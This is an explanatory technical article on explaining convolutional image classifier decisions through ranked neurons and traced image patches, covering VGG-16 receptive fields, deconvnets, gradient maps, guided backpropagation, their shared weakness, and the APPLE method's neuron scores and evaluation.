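# Explaining convolutional network decisions through influential and stable neurons and the image regions behind them

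## What it means to explain a decision through neurons

A convolutional neural network is a program that processes images by sliding small learned pattern detectors across them, layer after layer. When used as a classifier, it takes in a picture and returns a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "person" and "no person", or a thousand kinds of object. Training sets the network's internal numbers, often more than a hundred million of them, and nobody specifies what any of them is for. Explaining a decision means finding out what in the picture and inside the network produced the score.

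One family of explanations uses the network's neurons, which are its internal pattern detectors. An analyst ranks the neurons by how much they seem to matter to a decision, traces the top few back to patches of the image, and reads those patches as the evidence the network used. Two linked methods from Carnegie Mellon University automated this in 2017. Sandeep Konam's master's thesis presented one of them, APPLE. *Towards Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks via Input Resampling* (Lengerich, Konam and colleagues, 2017) kept APPLE's outline but changed how it ranks neurons. The method in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) still starts the same way, by scoring every neuron in a layer, keeping the highest scorers and making a picture of what they respond to.

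### The parts of a convolutional classifier

Lengerich and colleagues set out to explain VGG-16, a network whose architecture is simple enough to follow by hand. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) describes its design. The network takes a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue.

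The first convolutional layer holds 64 filters. A filter is a small block of learned weights, here 3 wide, 3 high and 3 deep (one slice per colour). At every position in the picture the network multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath them, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. That last operation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. For filter $k$ at position $(i,j)$ the whole calculation is

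$$a_k(i,j)=\max\Big(0,\; b_k+\sum_{c}\sum_{u=-1}^{1}\sum_{v=-1}^{1}F_k(c,u,v)\,x_c(i+u,\,j+v)\Big)$$

where $x_c$ is the input grid for colour $c$, $F_k$ the filter's weights and $b_k$ its bias. The output of one filter is a new grid, called a channel or feature map, with large values wherever the picture locally matches the filter's pattern. The 64 channels then serve as the input to the second layer, whose filters are therefore 64 deep, and so on through 13 convolutional layers.

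The network applies max pooling after layers 2, 4, 7, 10 and 13. It divides each channel into blocks of 2 by 2 and keeps only the largest value in each, which halves the width and height. The number of channels grows from 64 in the first layer to 512 in the last six. Three fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from the whole layer below, turn the last channels into class scores. Softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

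Explaining a class's score is different from explaining its probability. *Feature Visualization* (2017) points out that the easiest way to raise the probability of a class is often to make the alternatives unlikely. A neuron can thus raise the probability of "person" by lowering the score of "lamp post", without adding to the score of "person".

### Neurons and single activations

One channel in VGG-16's third layer contains 112 × 112 = 12,544 numbers, all from the same filter. Authors use the word "neuron" for different things. In *Feature Visualization*, a neuron is one of these numbers, at one position, and the whole grid is a channel; the textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) uses the word in the same way. Lengerich and colleagues have each neuron pass a "signal matrix" to the next layer, so their neuron is the whole grid. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding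 the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, call the same thing a unit, meaning one filter with a signal at every image position. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, use "neuron" for a single weight, and warn that setting one weight to zero cuts one connection, which is not the same as switching off a filter (a filter in VGG-16's third layer has 576 weights).

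Below, a *neuron* is a whole channel, meaning one learned filter and its map of activations over image positions. A *single activation* is the value of one neuron at one position.

Counting each channel as one neuron, VGG-16 has 4,224 neurons in its convolutional layers, and about 13.5 million single activations for any one picture. Ranking the neurons is manageable, but it requires reducing each neuron's map to one number, which can hide a good deal. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, estimated how far each position of each channel raised or lowered the output of ResNet-50, another standard classifier. In the earlier layers, the sizes of a channel's upward and downward effects were strongly correlated. A neuron there can therefore have a small net effect either because it does almost nothing or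 because it has large effects that cancel.

### How much of the image one activation can depend on

The receptive field of an activation is the part of the input image that can affect it. In the first layer, this is a square of 3 by 3 pixels. The square is larger in deeper layers because each activation there is computed from values that already depend on several pixels.

Its size follows from two facts about each layer: the width $k$ of its filter or pooling block, and its stride $s$, the number of positions the filter moves at each step. Let $r$ be the width of the receptive field in pixels, and $j$ the distance in pixels between neighbouring activations. Both start at 1, at the image itself, and each layer $l$ updates them:

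$$r_l=r_{l-1}+(k_l-1)\,j_{l-1},\qquad j_l=j_{l-1}\,s_l$$

Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, run the recursion in the other direction, from the output to the image, and solve it to get the same total, $r_0=1+\sum_{l}(k_l-1)\prod_{i<l}s_i$, where $r_0$ is the receptive field size in image pixels.

In VGG-16, every filter has width 3 and stride 1, and every pooling block has width 2 and stride 2. Neurons in the first two convolutional layers have receptive fields 3 and 5 pixels wide. The first pooling adds 1 pixel and doubles the spacing between neighboring neurons to 2, so layer 3 adds 2 × 2 pixels and reaches 10. Layer 4 reaches 14, and the second pooling brings the width to 16 and the spacing to 4. Layers 5, 6 and 7 add 8 each, reaching 40. The third pooling adds 4, layers 8 to 10 add 16 each, the fourth pooling adds 8, and layers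 11 to 13 add 32 each.

| Convolutional layer | Neurons | Width of each map | Receptive field (pixels) | Share of a 224 × 224 image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 128 | 112 | 10 × 10 | 0.2% |
| 7 | 256 | 56 | 40 × 40 | 3% |
| 9 | 512 | 28 | 76 × 76 | 12% |
| 10 | 512 | 28 | 92 × 92 | 17% |
| 13 | 512 | 14 | 196 × 196 | 77% |

(Araujo and colleagues list 212 for VGG-16, which is the 196 of layer 13 plus 16 for the last pooling.)

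These figures are upper limits, because only pixels inside the field can affect the activation, and some of those may have almost no effect. Pixels near the centre have more paths through the network to the activation than pixels at the edge. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) found in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that the effect falls off from the centre in a bell curve, and that the region with any real effect fills only a fraction of the calculated square.

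Lengerich and colleagues took patches only from layers 3 to 9. Patches from layers 1 and 2 were too small to be useful, and those from layer 10 upwards, they report, covered most of the image. The size they report for layer 10 seems inconsistent with the recursion, which gives a single activation there only a sixth of the area of a standard input. The difference is probably because they traced whole neurons. A neuron can be active at many positions at once, so its patch may cover many receptive fields side by side.

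### Three steps, and the claim behind each

The more familiar way to explain an image classifier is a saliency map, a heatmap of the pixels that most affected the output. Bau and colleagues describe such maps as showing *where* a network looks, and the study of its units as showing *what* it looks for. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) explains that a heatmap sums over the neurons at each position, which hides which detectors mattered, while a ranking of neurons sums over positions and so loses the location. Ranking the neurons and then tracing each one back to the image can preserve both, but it requires a longer chain of inference.

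Ranking neurons explains a decision only if the output depends on the top-ranked neurons. This dependence is called influence, meaning how much the output would change if a neuron's activation changed. Strong activation is a poor measure of influence because, as Melander and colleagues note, a highly active neuron can lower the output. The most direct way to measure influence is ablation, which means removing a neuron, usually by setting its activation to zero everywhere, and observing how the output changes.

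Bau and colleagues zeroed neurons in a VGG-16 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. Removing the 20 neurons (out of 512) in the last convolutional layer that mattered most for "ski resort" cut the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 53.5%, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy over all the classes barely changed. The four neurons whose removal did the most damage detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. This is strong evidence that the network depends on these neurons across many pictures of ski resorts, but explaining one decision requires showing that dependence for one picture. "Importance" can also mean different things. Chen and colleagues measure it in three ways (the accuracy lost on removal, the sensitivity to disturbance, and whether retraining can make up the loss) and do not assume that something important by one measure is important by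 the others.

Tracing a neuron back to the image produces an attribution map, which scores each pixel or region by how much it contributed to a chosen output or neuron. Lengerich and colleagues made theirs with a deconvnet, a network that runs the classifier's layers in reverse, from a chosen activation down to the pixels. This step depends on the claim that the backward map shows what drove the neuron. If it does, altering the highlighted pixels should change the neuron's activation much more than altering the rest.

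This claim concerns only the neuron's input, and the claim about the ranking concerns only the neuron's effect on the output. Melander and colleagues use the neuroscience terms "receptive field" for the input side and "projective field" for the output side, and argue that an account of what a neuron contributes has to measure both. According to Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, most published explanations of neurons cover only the input side.

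Then somebody has to look at the patches and name what is in them, which assumes that each patch contains the feature the network used and not merely the object. A patch holds an object, its outline, its texture and whatever lies behind it. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) describe a neuron in their network's fifth layer whose nine most exciting patches seemed to have little in common. Projecting the activations back to pixels showed that they came from the grass in the background. Anyone with only the patches would have looked for a theme in the foreground objects. Some neurons have no single theme. *Feature Visualization* shows one that responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars, and a single patch with a car in it would suggest a plain car detector.

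Lengerich and colleagues judged their patches partly by the share that contained pixels of a person. This measure is a reasonable check on whether the patches fall on people, but it does not show whether the network recognised those people by their own features.

The word for what all this is after is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the network's output depends on. It is separate from how convincing the explanation looks. (Oikarinen and colleagues use "faithful" more narrowly, for how well a description fits a neuron's activations, whatever the neuron then does to the output.)

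### A person detector that relies on the pavement

Suppose every training photograph with a person in it comes from a city street, and the photographs without people come from fields and rooms. One of the network's neurons learns to respond to the texture of paving stones and largely determines the "person" score. Another neuron responds to heads, because heads are common in the training pictures, but the layers above give it almost no weight. The network then correctly classifies a photograph of a woman on a pavement as "person".

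Little of this is invented. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, treat reliance on backgrounds as a standard failure of image classifiers. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reports that CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, tends to label pictures containing railway tracks "locomotive" or "bullet train", even when the object shown is unrelated to trains.

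An analyst who ranks neurons by activity may well put the head neuron first. The analyst would be right to trace that neuron to the woman's head, but wrong to rank it first, because ablating it would not change the score. Zeiler and Fergus found something similar in a real network. In a picture of a car, the strongest neuron in the top convolutional layer responded to lettering on the bodywork, but when they slid a grey square across the picture, the class probability was most sensitive to the wheel.

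Even when a better ranking picks the pavement neuron, the trace from that neuron back to the image can be wrong. Some backward maps might highlight strong edges whichever neuron they start from, and the strongest edges in this photograph outline the woman's legs against pale stone. The analyst who reports legs describes the map accurately, but covering the legs would barely reduce the pavement neuron's activity.

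Even with the right neuron and an accurate map, an analyst can misinterpret what the neuron responds to. For example, the map may mark the paving at the bottom of a picture, but the patch cut from it also contains a pair of shoes, and the analyst labels the neuron "feet". Ablating the neuron or covering the whole patch would lower the score, as the analyst expects, so neither test would expose the mistake. Replacing the paving with grass and leaving the shoes alone would expose it, because that edit separates the two things in the patch.

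In each of these cases the patch contains part of the woman, so it would count as a success if we scored patches by whether they overlap a person.

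## Tracing a neuron back to pixels (2011–2016)

A ranking leaves the analyst with a short list of neurons, each of which is a grid of numbers. To turn one of these numbers, called an activation, into a picture, researchers sent a signal from it backwards through the network's layers to the pixels. Three versions of this method appeared in 2013 and 2014: the deconvnet (which Lengerich and colleagues used), the gradient map and guided backpropagation. They work in almost the same way, and in 2016 a simple experiment revealed the same weakness in all three.

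### Switches

The deconvnet began as a model of images with no classifier attached. Zeiler, Taylor and Fergus (2011), in *Adaptive Deconvolutional Networks for Mid and High Level Feature Learning*, trained four layers of filters to reconstruct photographs by adding together filters placed at the right positions. Max pooling between the layers discards the position of the value it keeps, which reconstruction needs, so they stored that position and called it a switch.

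Suppose a 2 by 2 block holds 0.2 and 0.9 in its top row and 0 and 0.4 below. Pooling passes on the 0.9, and the switch records "top right". On the way down, some other number arrives for this block, say 5. Unpooling writes the 5 at the top right and zeros in the other three places, without using the 0.9.

The model uses the same filters for every image, but the switches are set separately for each one. Zeiler and colleagues traced one activation in the same fourth-layer feature map down to the pixels for photographs of faces, cougars, a sunflower and a schooner, and got quite different pictures. They regarded this as a strength, since a few filters could fit many shapes. The drawback they saw was that the feature maps of two images are not directly comparable, because the same activation produces different pixel patterns under each image's switches.

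### The deconvnet on a trained classifier

In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus attached this machinery to an ordinary classifier for the thousand classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The deconvnet learns nothing here. It reuses the classifier's own filters, as follows:

1. Run the image forward through the classifier and record the switches at every pooling layer.
2. Pick one single activation and set every other activation in its layer to zero, including the same neuron's activations at other positions.
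3. If the classifier pools at this point, unpool by placing each value where its switch points.
4. Apply a ReLU to the signal.
5. Apply the transposed filters. On the way up, a filter gathers a small block of values, across all the neurons below, into one number. On the way down, the transposed filter spreads one number over the same block in proportion to the same weights. Where blocks overlap, the contributions add up.
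6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each layer below until the signal reaches the pixels.

If $R_l$ is the backward signal at the output of layer $l$, one step down is

$$R_{l-1}=F_l^{\top}\max\big(0,\;U_l R_l\big)$$

where $F_l^{\top}$ stands for the transposed filters and $U_l$ for the unpooling (which does nothing in a layer without pooling). The photograph enters this formula only through the switches inside $U_l$. The sizes of the activations in the lower layers do not appear, and neither do the biases. Even the value of the chosen activation affects only the brightness of the result: double it and every pixel doubles.

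A deconvnet therefore needs pooling to reveal anything about a particular image. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) point out in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* that without pooling layers it returns an average of the relevant features, regardless of the image. In VGG-16 the first pooling comes after layer 2, so the image shapes the result only from layer 3 upwards. Each neuron in layers 1 and 2 gives the same pattern for every image, apart from the pattern's position and brightness, and in layer 1 that pattern is the neuron's filter.

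Zeiler and Fergus wanted the picture to show which input pattern had caused the activation. That was reasonable to expect of the 2011 model, because training had fitted its filters to rebuild images in the downward pass. A classifier's filters are trained to tell classes apart, not to produce a good picture when run in reverse. Samek and colleagues make a related criticism, that no theoretical criterion connects the deconvnet's picture to the network's output in a measurable way.

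For each neuron, Zeiler and Fergus traced the nine strongest activations in ImageNet's validation images back to pixels. The resulting images showed corners and edges for layer 2, textures such as mesh and lettering for layer 3, dogs' faces and birds' legs for layer 4, and whole objects in many poses for layer 5.

The pictures also helped Zeiler and Fergus improve AlexNet, a classifier from 2012 whose first filters moved across the image four pixels at a time. Pictures from its second layer showed aliasing artefacts, false patterns caused by sampling too coarsely. Zeiler and Fergus cut the step to two pixels and the width of the filters from 11 pixels to 7. The share of validation images whose correct class was missing from the network's top five guesses fell from 18.1%, in their own copy of AlexNet, to 16.5%. This is decent evidence that pictures from the lowest layers reflect the filters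 there. As the formula suggests, the photograph affects the pictures least in those layers.

### Covering the image with a grey square

To check the pictures from the top convolutional layer, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph. At each position they recorded the probability of the correct class and the total activation of the layer-5 neuron that had responded most strongly to the uncovered image. They published three examples.

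For a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, tracing the strongest neuron back to pixels showed the dog's face. Covering the face lowered both the neuron's activation and the probability of "Pomeranian", so the neuron and the network's decision depended on the same part of the image. With the face covered and the ball still visible, the network classified the image as "tennis ball".

In the other two examples, the strongest neuron and the class probability depended on different parts of the image. In the car photograph described earlier, covering the lettering reduced the strongest neuron's activation, but the class probability was most sensitive to the wheel. In a photograph with several people and a dog, the strongest neuron responded to the faces, while the class probability depended on the dog. Zeiler and Fergus attribute this difference to the classifier's use of many neurons at once.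 An analyst who traced only the strongest neuron would have reported lettering as the evidence for a car and human faces as the evidence for a dog.

Covering the region shown in the deconvnet's backward picture also caused a strong drop in the neuron's activation, and they took this as proof that the picture corresponds to the structure that stimulates the neuron. The check supports only the weaker claim that the picture is in the right place. Covering the lettering removes whatever the neuron was responding to there, so its activation would fall just as much if the picture were an outline of everything in that area. To test the picture's content, they would have needed to compare it with the picture for a second neuron that was active at the same place but responded to something else.

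The grey square can also affect the result, because convolutional networks are very sensitive to edges and a flat square adds four of them. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) found in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* that the colour of the square changed which features seemed important. Their software can fill the covered area with random pixel values instead, which lowers the risk of accidentally adding a feature.

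### Three rules for the ReLU

A month after the deconvnet came a method with a much clearer definition. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from the case in which a class score is just a weighted sum of pixels. The size of each weight then measures how much its pixel matters. A real network is not a weighted sum, but close to any given image $I_0$ a weighted sum approximates it:

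$$S_c(I)\approx w^{\top}I+b,\qquad w=\left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The derivative $w$ is the gradient map. For each pixel, it gives how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. One backward pass through the network computes the whole map. To draw it, Simonyan and colleagues dropped the signs and kept the largest of the three colour values at each pixel. The same calculation works for any neuron in place of the class score.

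A gradient map shows less than people often expect it to. Samek and colleagues explain that the derivative shows what change would make the image more or less like a car, which is different from what in the image counts as evidence for a car.

Simonyan and colleagues then compared the two backward passes layer by layer. Both use the same flipped filters at a convolution. At max pooling, both send the signal to the position of the maximum, which the deconvnet finds from its switches. The two methods differ only at the ReLU. The gradient calculation blocks a signal wherever the ReLU's input was negative in the forward pass, because a small change there would have had no effect. The deconvnet blocks a signal wherever the signal itself is negative, regardless of the forward pass.

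Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, added a third rule because they had built a network without max pooling, and so without switches. The deconvnet produced clear patterns for the network's lower layers but no sharp, recognisable structure for the higher ones. They reasoned that a neuron high in the network responds to many different patterns, so no single picture can represent it without information from a particular image. Their method, guided backpropagation, gets that information from the ReLUs by blocking a signal if either the forward input or the backward signal is negative.

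Write $x$ for the input to a ReLU in the forward pass, $R$ for the signal that arrives from above in the backward pass, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ for a factor that is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The signal that continues downwards is

$$R\cdot\mathbf{1}[x>0]\ \text{(gradient)},\qquad R\cdot\mathbf{1}[R>0]\ \text{(deconvnet)},\qquad R\cdot\mathbf{1}[x>0]\cdot\mathbf{1}[R>0]\ \text{(guided)}$$

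Here is what each rule does with the same four numbers:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward input $x$ | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Backward signal $R$ | 1 | 4 | −2 | −3 |
| Gradient map | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Deconvnet | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit 2 was off in the forward pass, so it cannot have contributed to the activation under study, yet it carries the strongest signal of the four units in the deconvnet. Unit 3 was on, and raising its input by 1 would have lowered the activation by 2. The gradient map keeps this negative value, while the deconvnet and guided backpropagation set it to zero. Guided backpropagation keeps only unit 1, which was on and raised the activation.

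Samek and colleagues note that because the deconvnet discards negative evidence and lets signals grow or shrink freely from layer to layer, nobody can write down how the numbers in the final map relate to the network's output. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their own method and say that neither it nor the deconvnet computes a true gradient.

Guided backpropagation produced by far the cleanest images. To compare it fairly with the deconvnet, Springenberg and colleagues added max pooling to their trained network to provide switches. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with or without the switches, but the deconvnet failed completely without them. Adding pooling after training might have disadvantaged the deconvnet, so they repeated the comparison on a network trained with pooling, and guided backpropagation again produced cleaner images. Grün and colleagues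 also found that it gave the sharpest images of the methods they tried on VGG-16. However, that sharpness could come from the photograph rather than the neuron.

### Changing the neuron and keeping the image

*Salient deconvolutional networks* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016) separates the choice of neuron from the information recorded from the image by writing every backward method as a function $M(e,r)$. Here $e$ selects the neuron to trace, and $r$ is everything the method records from the image during the forward pass. For the deconvnet, $r$ is the pooling switches. The gradient map and guided backpropagation also record the ReLU masks, which mark whether each ReLU's input was positive.

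In the usual practice, the choice of neuron affects both inputs. Zeiler and Fergus searched a large collection for the images that most excited a neuron, then traced the neuron in those images. If a neuron responds to dogs' faces, the search returns photographs of dogs' faces. A method that merely redrew the photograph would then produce a picture that looked right for the neuron, even if $e$ had no effect.

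So they held $r$ fixed and varied $e$. They ran one photograph of a house forward through AlexNet and kept its switches and masks. Then they ran each of the three backward methods from the centre of the image with three starting signals: the most active neuron, another neuron picked at random from those that produced a picture, and a random positive mixture of all the neurons. They did this from pool5, the output of AlexNet's last convolutional stage, and from fc8, the layer of class scores. Their own sharpest method, DeSaliNet, uses the same ReLU rule as guided backpropagation.

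The picture barely changed with the neuron, particularly in the deeper layer, though it should have if it described the neuron. Even the random mixture, which corresponds to no single neuron, gave nearly the same picture as the most active neuron. Mahendran and Vedaldi conclude that the output depends mainly on $r$ and that these methods describe individual neurons poorly, especially deep ones.

A rough count makes the result less surprising. In layer 13 of VGG-16, the analyst picks one neuron out of 512. The four pooling layers below that layer hold about 1.5 million switches, each recording one of four positions, and the ReLUs there add some 13 million on-or-off values. Most of these lie within the neuron's receptive field. The photograph determines all of them, so they stay the same when the analyst picks another neuron.

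The count alone does not prove that the photograph influences the picture more than the neuron does, since a method could make little use of what it records. The transposed filters probably explain the rest. Each one spreads the signal from a single neuron over many neurons in the layer below, whose filters spread it again. After a few layers, the signal has reached most of the network's low-level edge and colour detectors, wherever it began, and the switches and masks then determine where it lands. This would also explain why the effect is worst in deep layers. In layer 1, the neuron determines the whole picture because the signal has no lower layers to spread through.

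Mahendran and Vedaldi also measured how much information about the image the switches and masks contain. They trained networks to reconstruct a photograph from AlexNet's output and the switches, the masks, or both. The reconstruction error was 36% lower with switches alone than with masks alone. With both, it was 15% lower than with switches alone.

They compare this information to the phase of a Fourier transform, which breaks an image down into waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). If we keep the phases of a photograph and replace the amplitudes with random numbers, we can still recognise the edges. Switches and masks likewise record where activations occurred and whether they were positive, but not how strong they were. This information is enough to draw the outlines of a house, whichever neuron supplies the starting signal.

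The gradient map is a true derivative, so if two neurons give similar gradient maps, both may simply be sensitive to the same pixels. They could even respond to those pixels in opposite directions, since a map that drops the signs would look the same for both. Such maps are correct but do not help to tell the neurons apart. Maps from the deconvnet and guided backpropagation are not correct in this sense, because they are not the derivative of anything.

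Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, effectively ran the same test on people. They took photographs that contained exactly two kinds of labelled object, made a backward map for each of the two class scores, and asked 43 online workers which object each map depicted. Random guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The workers were right 53% of the time with deconvnet maps and 44% with guided backpropagation maps, although the latter look better. Multiplying either kind of map by a coarse heatmap computed separately for each class raised the figure to 61%. The deconvnet and guided backpropagation maps started from class scores, not from neurons in the middle of a network, but they failed in the way that Mahendran and Vedaldi's result predicts.

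The 2016 test compared pictures only by eye, without a score for how similar they were. Mahendran and Vedaldi's deconvnet pictures were also less sharp than those Zeiler and Fergus had published, perhaps because Zeiler and Fergus had used a customised AlexNet, which Mahendran and Vedaldi could not obtain to check. The deconvnet may therefore have been more selective on Zeiler and Fergus's network, where one neuron's pictures showed the grass in the background and not the objects in front. Later work has mostly gone against this reading. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) derives mathematically that a deconvnet with max pooling approximately recovers the input image, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites tests with random weights as a reason not to base strong claims about a model's reasoning on guided backpropagation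 alone. The problem also affects newer methods. *CASE* (2025) reports that many of their heatmaps, which are built from a network's activations, are nearly identical for different class labels.

### What a patch can still tell

A backward signal that starts from one position can only reach pixels inside that activation's receptive field, so the map is in the right place and has the right maximum extent, whether or not the network is trained. When Mahendran and Vedaldi gave the backward pass random filter weights and no recorded information, the patch still had the extent set by the architecture. When they brightened the faint parts of an ordinary map, they found that it filled the whole receptive field but was weaker at the sides. A patch cut around the bright part is therefore smaller than the area the activation can depend on.

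Within that area, the methods emphasise different parts of the image. Mahendran and Vedaldi used the maps to separate the main object from the background in 4,276 photographs, and scored the results by intersection over union (the area shared by the predicted and true outlines, divided by the total area they cover). With AlexNet, gradient maps scored 57% and guided-style maps 56%. Deconvnet maps scored 48%, barely above the 46% from using the same blurred spot for every photograph. The gradient and guided maps thus tend to highlight the main object whichever neuron they start from. If that object is a person, a patch that contains the person is weak evidence that the neuron detects people. The deconvnet has much less of this bias, but this is because its response is nearly uniform in deep layers, which makes its patches close to plain crops of the receptive field.

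Two neurons from the same layer, traced in the same photograph, will yield very similar patches if they are active at the same position, whatever each neuron responds to. For example, a neuron for shoes and a neuron for paving stones, both active at the woman's feet, would each yield the outline of a shoe against stone. Neurons active at different positions will yield different patches, but the analyst could see that difference in the two activation maps without a backward pass. The receptive-field recursion gives the size of the crop, and the position of the strongest activation determines where to cut it.

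Zeiler and Fergus's grids of nine images partly avoid this problem. Each neuron has its own nine images, and a common theme among them is real information about the neuron, even if the backward pass adds little. An explanation of a single decision, however, uses only one image for all the neurons.

How badly this affects the patches of Lengerich and colleagues depends on the layer. They used layers 3 to 9, which have between one and three pooling layers beneath them. In AlexNet, changing the neuron already made little difference at pool5, the third pooling layer. Judging by the number of pooling layers, their patches from layers 8 and 9 should depend about as little on the neuron as those in the test, while patches from layers 3 and 4 should depend on it more. This is an estimate, because nobody in this period ran the test on those layers.

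Mahendran later needed pictures of individual neurons in a network that had learned from motion in video. In his thesis, *Self-Supervised Learning Using Motion and Visualizing Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), he judged all three backward methods unsuitable for this and instead searched for images that excite a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. The search starts from noise and adjusts the pixels step by step. The switches and masks change along with the pixels, so no photograph fixes the result in advance. But the resulting picture shows what the neuron responds to in general and contains nothing from the photograph whose classification the analyst wants to explain.

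## Ranking neurons by weights and activations (2017–2018)

Zeiler and Fergus picked neurons to inspect largely by hand and interpreted the resulting pictures by eye, which is impractical for a network with thousands of neurons. APPLE (Automatic Patch Pattern Labeling for Explanation) automates both steps. It ranks a layer's neurons with a formula, traces the top five back to image patches with a deconvnet, and uses a second classifier to name what each patch contains.

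The method came out of research on drones. *Vision-Based Navigation and Deep-Learning Explanation for Autonomy* (Konam, 2017) describes a drone that flies forward unless its image classifier detects a person. If the drone stops, its user needs to know whether the person or something else in the scene caused it to stop.

### Four scores

A neuron affects later layers through its activations and the weights those layers apply to them. Konam reasoned that a neuron with large values of either may contribute a lot to the classification. He added the variance of each because uneven values might indicate a neuron that responds to changes in intensity, such as those at the edges of objects.

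Let $a_k(i,j)$ be the activation of neuron $k$ at position $(i,j)$, and let $G_m(k,u,v)$ be the weight that filter $m$ in the next layer applies to neuron $k$ at offset $(u,v)$. The four scores are

$$\text{activation sum}=\sum_{i,j}a_k(i,j),\qquad \text{activation variance}=\operatorname{Var}_{i,j}\,a_k(i,j)$$

$$\text{weight sum}=\sum_{m,u,v}G_m(k,u,v),\qquad \text{weight variance}=\operatorname{Var}_{m,u,v}\,G_m(k,u,v)$$

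Konam's formulas cover the rows and columns of one weight matrix but do not specify how to combine the matrices of different filters. The version here pools them all. A neuron in layer 5 of VGG-16 has 3,136 activations for each image and 2,304 outgoing weights, nine for each of the 256 filters in layer 6. Each score reduces either the activations or the weights to a single number.

The weight sum keeps the signs of the weights, so large positive and negative weights can cancel. If neuron A has outgoing weights of 0.5, −0.5, 0.4 and −0.4, and all four of neuron B's are 0.1, the weight sum is 0 for A and 0.4 for B, so B ranks first. Weight variance ranks A first, with 0.205 for A and 0 for B. Removing A would probably disturb the next layer more, since its weights are four or five times as large in magnitude. A neuron whose outgoing weights are all strongly negative would rank last by weight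 sum, even if it suppresses much of the next layer.

A network's weights are also the same for every photograph, so a ranking by weights alone would pick the same five neurons in a layer for a polar bear and for a lamp post. Konam therefore skipped any neuron that was inactive on the given image. The later paper, *Understanding Convolutional Networks with APPLE* (Konam, Quah and colleagues, 2017), gives this condition as an activation of at least zero, which every activation satisfies after a ReLU. The thesis requires an activation above zero, which is presumably the intended condition.

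None of the four formulas includes the class score, so for a given photograph an analyst gets the same neurons whether the question is why the network answered "polar bear" or why it did not answer "dog".

### From a neuron to a named body part

Konam and colleagues applied APPLE to three kinds of object. For polar bears and Great Pyrenees (a breed of large white dog) they used a VGG-16 already trained on ImageNet. For people they trained a VGG-16 on INRIA, a collection of photographs with and without pedestrians. The procedure for one photograph is:

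1. Run the photograph through the network and record the classification and all the activations.
2. Rank the 256 neurons in each of layers 5, 6 and 7 by one of the four scores and keep the top five in each layer.
3. Trace each of these 15 neurons back to the pixels with a deconvnet and take the resulting patch of the image.
4. Run a separate patch classifier on each patch to find the most likely label.
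5. Sort the patches by the patch classifier's confidence and show them with their labels as the explanation.

Konam's thesis had used layers 3 to 9, which gave 35 patches per photograph. The paper narrowed the range so that patches would be large enough to train a patch classifier but small enough to have one label.

The patch classifier is a set of support vector machines, a standard type of classifier that predates deep learning. Konam and colleagues trained one for each kind of object, on about 480 crops they cut out by hand. The labels were eyes, ears, nose, fur and paws for animals, and head, torso, hand, leg and foot for people. A sixth label, "none", covered the background and any part of the object that was hard to make out. The patch classifier correctly labeled 80% of the crops held back from training.

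This list of labels limits what APPLE can find. If a network recognised polar bears by the snow around them, the best label for the crucial patch would be "none", and a likely mistake would be "fur". The patch classifier also labels patches only by their appearance, without access to the neuron.

### The test on 360 photographs

For the main test, Konam and colleagues collected 120 photographs of each kind of object from the internet, choosing them for variety in pose, lighting and surroundings. They inspected the patches by hand and recorded whether each patch contained any pixels of the object and whether the patch classifier's label was correct. Each score produced 5,400 patches. For comparison, they drew five neurons at random from each layer.

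| How the neurons were chosen | Patches touching the object | Correct label | Correct label among the top two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight sum | 91% | 61.0% | 81.0% |
| Weight variance | 92% | 63.2% | 78.4% |
| Activation sum | 93% | 69.7% | 83.2% |
| Activation variance | 91% | 64.1% | 87.1% |
| At random | 54% | 61.4% | 78.2% |

The random draw improved on the thesis, which had no baseline. In the thesis, Konam tested ten photographs of polar bears and found that 91% to 94% of patches touched the bear, but could not tell how much of this came from the ranking. In the larger test, 54% of patches touched the object when neurons were picked at random. The gap between 54% and 91% is far too large to be chance, so the scores do select neurons whose patches fall on the object more often.

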